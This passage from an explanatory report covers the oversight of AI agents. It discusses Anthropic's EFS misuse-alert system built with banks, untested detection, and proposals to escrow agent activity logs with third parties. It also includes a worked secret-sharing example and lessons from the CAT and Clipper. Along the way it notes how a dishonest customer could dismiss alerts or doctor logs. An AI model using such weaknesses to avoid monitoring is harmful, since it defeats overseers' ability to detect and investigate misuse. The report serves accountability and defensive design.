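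Turow told Metz that the customer decides how to respond to an alert. Abdullahi described the customer's team reporting back to Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic expects an answer. Anthropic also receives an alert, so it would know if a case was still open after two weeks. Its usage policies still apply, so it could presumably suspend a customer who never replied, as AWS may on Bedrock.

A false answer from a customer is harder to deal with than no answer. Suppose the analyst who reviews the bank's Safety Cases is misusing the model. He closes the case as a false alarm, and Anthropic cannot open the transcript to check. The bank could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve each closure, especially for cases about the security team's own accounts. Anthropic could look for customers that dismiss an unusually high share of their cases, but it could not tell from the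 numbers alone whether those customers were dishonest or the software was flagging harmless work. The original 30-day rule was better in this respect because Anthropic's reviewers could read the flagged text.

### What the banks asked for

Banks played an unusually large part in designing the safeguards. Anthropic worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Scott DePasquale, who runs the group, said that eight of its members had worked out what a systemically important bank would need before it could use these models. They considered who should hold the data and the keys, what data automated review could access and when a person could review it.

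The banks objected to an outside reviewer, not to monitoring itself. Large companies have long monitored their employees for misconduct, and according to Anthropic they wanted help extending this to agents. Under EFS, bank staff already cleared to see non-public information check the alerts, and the bank does not have to add Anthropic to its list of companies that store sensitive data.

Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, said the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". He called the records "our logs", which could lead other buyers to think the bank can read them like any other log.

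His statement is one of more than a dozen that Anthropic published with the September announcement. They came from companies that had helped design the system or planned to use it, some of which sell products or services built on Claude. Anthropic had not yet released EFS, so the companies were commenting on its design. Their statements are fairly good evidence that the design meets the custody requirements of large, regulated companies, which know those requirements best, but not that the software catches attackers. Help Net Security described the more than 100 companies Anthropic consulted as a self-selected group of large buyers. A small clinic might find the alert queue a much heavier burden than Wells Fargo would.

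### Whether the detection works

No one appears to have independently tested EFS's detection. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* noted in September that the system's effectiveness and false alarm rate would have to be evaluated once it was in wider use. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried it privately before the beta, but no detection figures from those trials seem to be public.

Anthropic is better placed than OpenAI to measure false alarms because customers report back on the cases they assess. It could publish the number of Safety Cases the software created each month, and the numbers that customers confirmed and dismissed. The accuracy of these figures would depend on the customers' reviews. An analyst who can see a harm category and an ID but not the text is mostly guessing, so it would help to know how many reviewers had a readable log.

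Customers' reports cannot reveal attacks that the software missed. To test for these, Anthropic could give an outside evaluator such as METR a test account with EFS and have it replay the GTG-1002 and GTG-10007 campaigns, using transcripts Anthropic kept from earlier investigations. Some replays could run at full speed and others over several weeks. The evaluator could then publish how many replays led to a Safety Case and how many requests the attacker had made by then.

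## Placing agent logs in escrow with a third party

A customer that stores its own agent logs can delete or withhold them, and a provider that stores them can read them. Escrow is meant to avoid both problems. An independent third party, the custodian, holds the logs or the keys to them and releases them only under conditions the parties agreed to beforehand. If the bank had deposited its invoice agent's log with a custodian, Harrow Paper could have asked the custodian for the record of call 140 without depending on the bank's honesty.

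Writers on the subject often compare log escrow to an aircraft's flight recorder. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that somebody other than the airline builds and seals the recorder, and an independent investigator decides when to open it. An ordinary agent log is more like a logbook that the crew writes.

### Proposals and services so far

As of December 2026, no escrow service for agent activity logs appears to be operating, though a few designs exist and some services do a related job.

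*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) comes closest to a full proposal. In its design, software outside the agent checks each significant action against the parties' contracts and records the time, the verdict and a fingerprint of the text. If the parties choose, a recorder also keeps the text itself in encrypted form, and their contract decides who holds it and when anyone may open it. The fingerprint later proves that the recording belongs to that event. Separating the recorded text from the basic log follows aviation rules, which protect cockpit voice recordings more strictly than flight data. Nobody has yet tested the design in use, and its threat model is still an open question.

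*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) is a draft internet standard that was due to expire in October 2026. Under it, an independent "Evidence Custodian" would receive a signed, numbered record of every payment, contract or other "material" action within five minutes of its capture. The custodian would get fingerprints and redacted summaries instead of the raw text, so it could confirm that the bank had not altered the fraudster's email but could not supply the email.

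The draft also requires the operator to redact at least one field of each payment record and keep a plain SHA-256 hash of the original value. If that field were an account number, anyone with the record could recover it by hashing guesses until one matched, so a keyed hash would be safer.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes an open-source logging package whose author, Brian Kuan, plans a paid "witness" service. The witness would store only the number of records and the latest fingerprint, which is enough to reveal that someone later deleted a day's records. Codekeeper's *AI escrow*, which starts at $599 a month, keeps a copy of a vendor's models, prompts and agents so that customers can carry on if the vendor fails. Codekeeper doesn't list activity logs among the things it stores.

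*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national escrow system for agents' identities that China has built and is due to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows who each person is, and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. To connect an agent to its owner, a legal authority has to compel both agencies. Because the system holds identities rather than logs, it would not show what the bank's own agent did.

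### Three ways to arrange it

| Design | Who holds the log | Who can read it before a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable deposit | The custodian | The custodian's staff, and anyone who breaks in | One break-in exposes every depositor |
| Sealed deposit | The custodian, in encrypted form | The customer, which keeps the key | The customer can refuse to hand over the key, or lose it |
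| Split key | The customer, in encrypted form | Any two of the three key holders, acting together | The customer can delete the file |

Only a readable deposit would let the custodian look for misuse itself. The custodian could also compare customers who buy from different providers, and catch a thief who spreads his requests over keys stolen from ten companies. But the bank would be giving a new company all the text it bought ZDR to keep away from the model provider.

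The custodian of a sealed deposit can guarantee only that the file survives unchanged. The deposit is still useful in court, because a judge can order the bank to produce the key and may draw conclusions if it refuses. It offers little protection against a customer who is the attacker and ignores the order.

Splitting the key removes the customer's veto. The table applies only if the bank keeps no spare copy of the whole key. The bank may well also keep an ordinary readable log for its own engineers, in which case the sealed copy is mainly useful for settling disputes about whether that log is accurate.

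### A two-of-three key

The usual way to split a key is a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The bank's software encrypts a session's log with a random key and divides that key among the bank, its auditor and its regulator, so that any two of them can rebuild the key.

This example uses a key of 4, though real keys are numbers of up to 78 digits. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11, so every result lies between 0 and 10. The software picks a second random number in that range, say 3, and calculates each share as 4 + 3*x*, where *x* is the holder's number.

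| Holder | *x* | 4 + 3*x* | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Auditor | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Regulator | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The shares are points on a straight line, and the key is the line's value at *x* = 0, so any two shares are enough to find it. If the auditor and the regulator want to open the log without the bank, they first subtract the auditor's share from the regulator's, which gives 2 − 10 = −8, and add 11 to get 3. The line therefore rises by 3 at each step. The auditor's share is two steps from *x* = 0, so the key is 10 − 6 = 4. The bank and the regulator would get the same key. Their shares are two steps apart and differ by 2 − 7 = −5, or 6 after adding 11, so each step is again 3, and the key is 7 − 3 = 4.

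The bank alone knows only that the key plus the step leaves a remainder of 7:

| If the key were | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the step would be | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Every possible key fits exactly one step, and the software was equally likely to have chosen any of the steps. All 11 keys are therefore as likely as they were before the bank received its share, and a faster computer would not help the bank find the key. The remainders are essential because, with ordinary addition of whole numbers from 0 to 10, a share of 7 would rule out keys 8, 9 and 10.

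Secret sharing keeps the log confidential but does not stop the bank from falsifying it. The bank's software had the whole key when it made the shares, so a dishonest bank could keep a copy and use it to encrypt a doctored log. To prevent this, the bank would have to send the auditor a fingerprint of the encrypted file as soon as the session ended. It would also need to put the file in write-once storage or store a second copy elsewhere, because even three intact shares are useless if the bank has deleted the file.

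Whoever combines two shares also gets the full key. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026), which concerns financial regulators rather than agents, describes a system that avoids this with threshold decryption. Each regulator uses its share to produce a partial result, and the partial results together open the record without anyone assembling the key. The system also logs each time regulators decrypt a record.

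### What an escrow contract has to settle

Log escrow could start from the rules used for software escrow. Codekeeper's contract lists the events that allow a release, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. When the beneficiary requests the material, Codekeeper notifies the vendor and allows time for a dispute before delivering it.

Bankruptcy is easy to confirm. Negligence by a bank's agent is not, and a custodian should not have to judge it. The contract could instead tie each trigger to a document the custodian can check:

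- a court order or a regulator's written demand
- a signed alert from the model provider that gives a request ID
- the bank's own consent
- for an unpaid supplier, the invoice, evidence that the money went to another account, and a complaint the bank has not answered for 30 days

An arbitrator could decide disputed requests. The last trigger would need careful drafting because Harrow Paper is not a party to the contract. However, English law lets a contract give an outsider an enforceable right if the contract makes that intention clear.

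Notifying the customer of a request for the logs is less risky under escrow than when the customer holds the only copy. A guilty customer could prepare excuses but couldn't destroy the copy already in the custodian's write-once storage. Giving the customer ten working days to object would therefore be reasonable in most cases, with a faster procedure for an attack in progress.

The release should cover as little as possible. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives every event its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. But it derives these keys from one key per batch, so anyone who forces the operator to surrender the batch key can open the whole batch. *TRUST* (2026), a design for auditing AI reasoning, gives each auditor the keys to the step under review and the steps immediately before it.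 Even that could be too narrow for the false payment. If "before" meant the previous call, the keys would open the approval but not the fraudster's email two calls earlier. The contract should probably define the unit of release as everything the agent did about one invoice.

It also needs a deletion date, such as 90 days after the session, with an extension for any open request. Under the split key, two of the three holders must erase their shares before the log becomes unreadable, because any two shares can reconstruct the key. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) similarly has trustees destroy their shares if the agreed condition never occurs. The bank cannot verify that a holder kept no copy. Emirdag's custodian has the opposite problem because it is never allowed to delete a record, and the draft leaves it to work out how to handle people's erasure requests.

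Liability may be the hardest term to agree on. Veridic's *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026), which is closely related to Emirdag's draft, defines custody to exclude any liability for the underlying transactions. That is fair, since the custodian did not make the payment, but it does not settle who pays if the custodian leaks the log, loses it or releases it to an impostor. A custodian charging the bank $599 a month would earn about $7,200 a year, which would not buy much insurance against exposing every invoice the bank has paid.

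Finally, the custodian may fail. The contract should state that the logs never become its property, so that a liquidator cannot sell them, and should name a successor. A sealed deposit is safer than a readable one, because the liquidator would hold only encrypted files. If the failed company held one share of a split key, the other two holders could rebuild the key, re-encrypt the logs under a new key and issue new shares. They would also need to delete the old encrypted copy, because the old shares could still open it.

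### Lessons from the Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a large central database of orders and trades in US shares and options. The exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies operate it under an SEC rule, and the SEC approved the plan for it in 2016.

The SEC's estimate at the time was $55.8 million a year. According to the law firm Katten, costs later passed $248 million a year. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* gives a budget of roughly $156 million for 2026, after a series of cuts. The SEC (2026) attributes part of the growth to far more trading than it had expected. The operators also had trouble agreeing on who should pay. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reported that a federal appeals court had struck down the funding model. An escrow service for agents could run into both problems, because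 tool calls are likely to grow faster than the budgets for storing them.

Privacy was the other source of conflict. In January 2026 the SEC approved an amendment under which the CAT stopped collecting customers' names, addresses, birth years and social security numbers. PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy* adds that the operators must delete the customer data they already hold. A regulator who needs to know who placed an order now asks the broker, which Katten calls a "request-response" system. In March the SEC also let the operators delete data more than three years old, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The following month, the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) opened a review of the whole system, including whether to abolish it. Commissioner Peirce called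 the CAT "troubled and troubling" in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*.

The comparison fits best when many companies deposit readable logs with the same custodian. After years of dispute, the SEC moved the most sensitive fields back to the firms that already had them and kept a central record of the rest. A similar arrangement for agent logs would have the custodian keep a metadata log while the customer keeps its own text and provides access on demand.

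In other respects the CAT is a poor model for escrow. Brokers must by law report to it, and regulators can search it without a trigger or notice to the customer, so it has none of the conditions that define escrow. It also stores data in fixed fields, which made it possible to drop the names and keep the trades. In an agent's log, names and account numbers appear in the text of emails, and the evidence may be lost if they are removed.

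### Clipper and the case against key escrow

Security researchers have argued about key escrow since 1993, when the US government proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key and combined the halves when investigators had legal authority to listen. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that the chip protected its access mechanism with a check value of only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 possibilities. A user could try false values until one passed the check, and investigators would then be unable to decrypt the call. The government eventually abandoned the plan.

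Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, set out the objections when governments again sought access to encrypted data. They made three main technical points:

- Modern systems discard keys after use so that a later theft cannot expose old messages, and guaranteed access would reverse this.
- Access mechanisms make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws.
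- A store of keys is a target worth a great deal of effort to attackers.

The point about targets applies fully to a custodian that holds readable logs, or all the keys to them, for hundreds of banks. Splitting the key weakens the point, since a thief would have to break into two organisations, unless the same auditor and regulator hold shares for every bank in the country. Those two would then be the target. The point about complexity applies to every version of escrow. Blaze's discovery concerned a small part of a chip that government experts had designed, whereas an escrow service would need working software at three organisations with different budgets.

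Discarding keys is less relevant to logs, because they are kept to be read later. The objection does apply to a customer that would otherwise keep nothing, such as a law firm that summarises documents under zero data retention.

Clipper was also a government plan to reach private conversations, whereas a company would choose log escrow and could cancel it. That difference would shrink if providers made escrow a condition of ZDR or regulators required it. He et al. face this problem in their account of China's identity system. They argue that dividing the records between two agencies answers the objection about targets and partly answers the one about complexity. They do not claim to answer the worry about precedent, and they concede that no mathematical barrier stops a state that orders both agencies to cooperate.

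### Whether the deposit breaches confidentiality

Giving readable logs to a custodian could itself break a bank's confidentiality promises. A bank's contracts often let it share confidential information with service providers, but they may not cover a custodian whose job includes releasing that information to outsiders. The bank would also have to add the custodian to its list of companies that store sensitive data, something the banks that helped design Anthropic's EFS were trying to avoid.

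The International Center for Law & Economics gives two examples of logs that carry several sets of duties. The tool-call logs of a hospital's claims agent can contain patient records that fall under US health privacy law and perhaps the GDPR. A software company that runs one agent for many customers may have a single stream of logs subject to many contracts, each with its own limits on access, storage and deletion. One escrow deposit with one deletion date could satisfy them all only if it followed the strictest.

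Encryption helps only partly. US health regulators treat a company that stores encrypted patient records as bound by the privacy rules even if it has no key, so a hospital would need the same kind of contract with a custodian that cannot read the logs as with any other. Under the split key, the log stays on the customer's systems and the other holders have only pieces of the key that are meaningless on their own, so it would be difficult to call the arrangement a disclosure.

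Releasing logs from escrow is a disclosure, however the escrow is designed. A court order normally overrides confidentiality duties. If a provider's alert or a supplier's complaint triggers the release, the customer needs permission from the people whose information is in the log, which it would have to get in its own contracts before depositing anything. A law firm worried about privilege could exclude client work from the deposit, but if its agents do only client work, it would have nothing to deposit.

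### What escrow adds to a customer's own log

A bank can already make later edits to its log visible by having an outside service timestamp it. Escrow also preserves the log if the bank deletes its copy or goes out of business, and keeps the bank from simply refusing to produce it. It gives investigators a way to get the log when the customer is the attacker, which neither OpenAI's Private Safety Processing nor EFS offers.

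Escrow does not make the log complete, because the custodian can preserve only what the bank's software recorded. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit that relies on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". Auditors check a company's books for omissions by tracing outside documents, such as a supplier's confirmation, into the accounts, but Zhao points out that by default there are no outside documents to check an agent's log against.

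A custodian could close this gap by running a gateway between the agent and the payment system and recording each call. The bank's payments would then depend on the custodian's servers, and the custodian would see every account number. *Who Audits Whom* notes that better evidence requires storing more records, and recommends reserving the strongest protection for the records that matter most. The bank could send only its agents' payments through the gateway.

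The parties also have to trust the custodian. Emirdag acknowledges that a custodian and an operator who collude can invent or suppress records without detection. Publishing fingerprints of the records on a public blockchain would stop them from rewriting a log afterwards, but they could still record a false one. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the cost of publishing at $2.30 for 100,000 events, or about half a cent for the invoice agent's 200 calls. They note that publishing fingerprints does not make the underlying text available, so the parties still need a separate agreement about who stores it and who may see it.

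Escrow would probably have made little difference in the case of the false payment if the bank was honest. A bank that kept its own log for 90 days and obeyed a court order would have given Harrow Paper the same emails, lookup and approval. Harrow Paper would have needed the custodian's copy if the bank had wiped the log on day 46.
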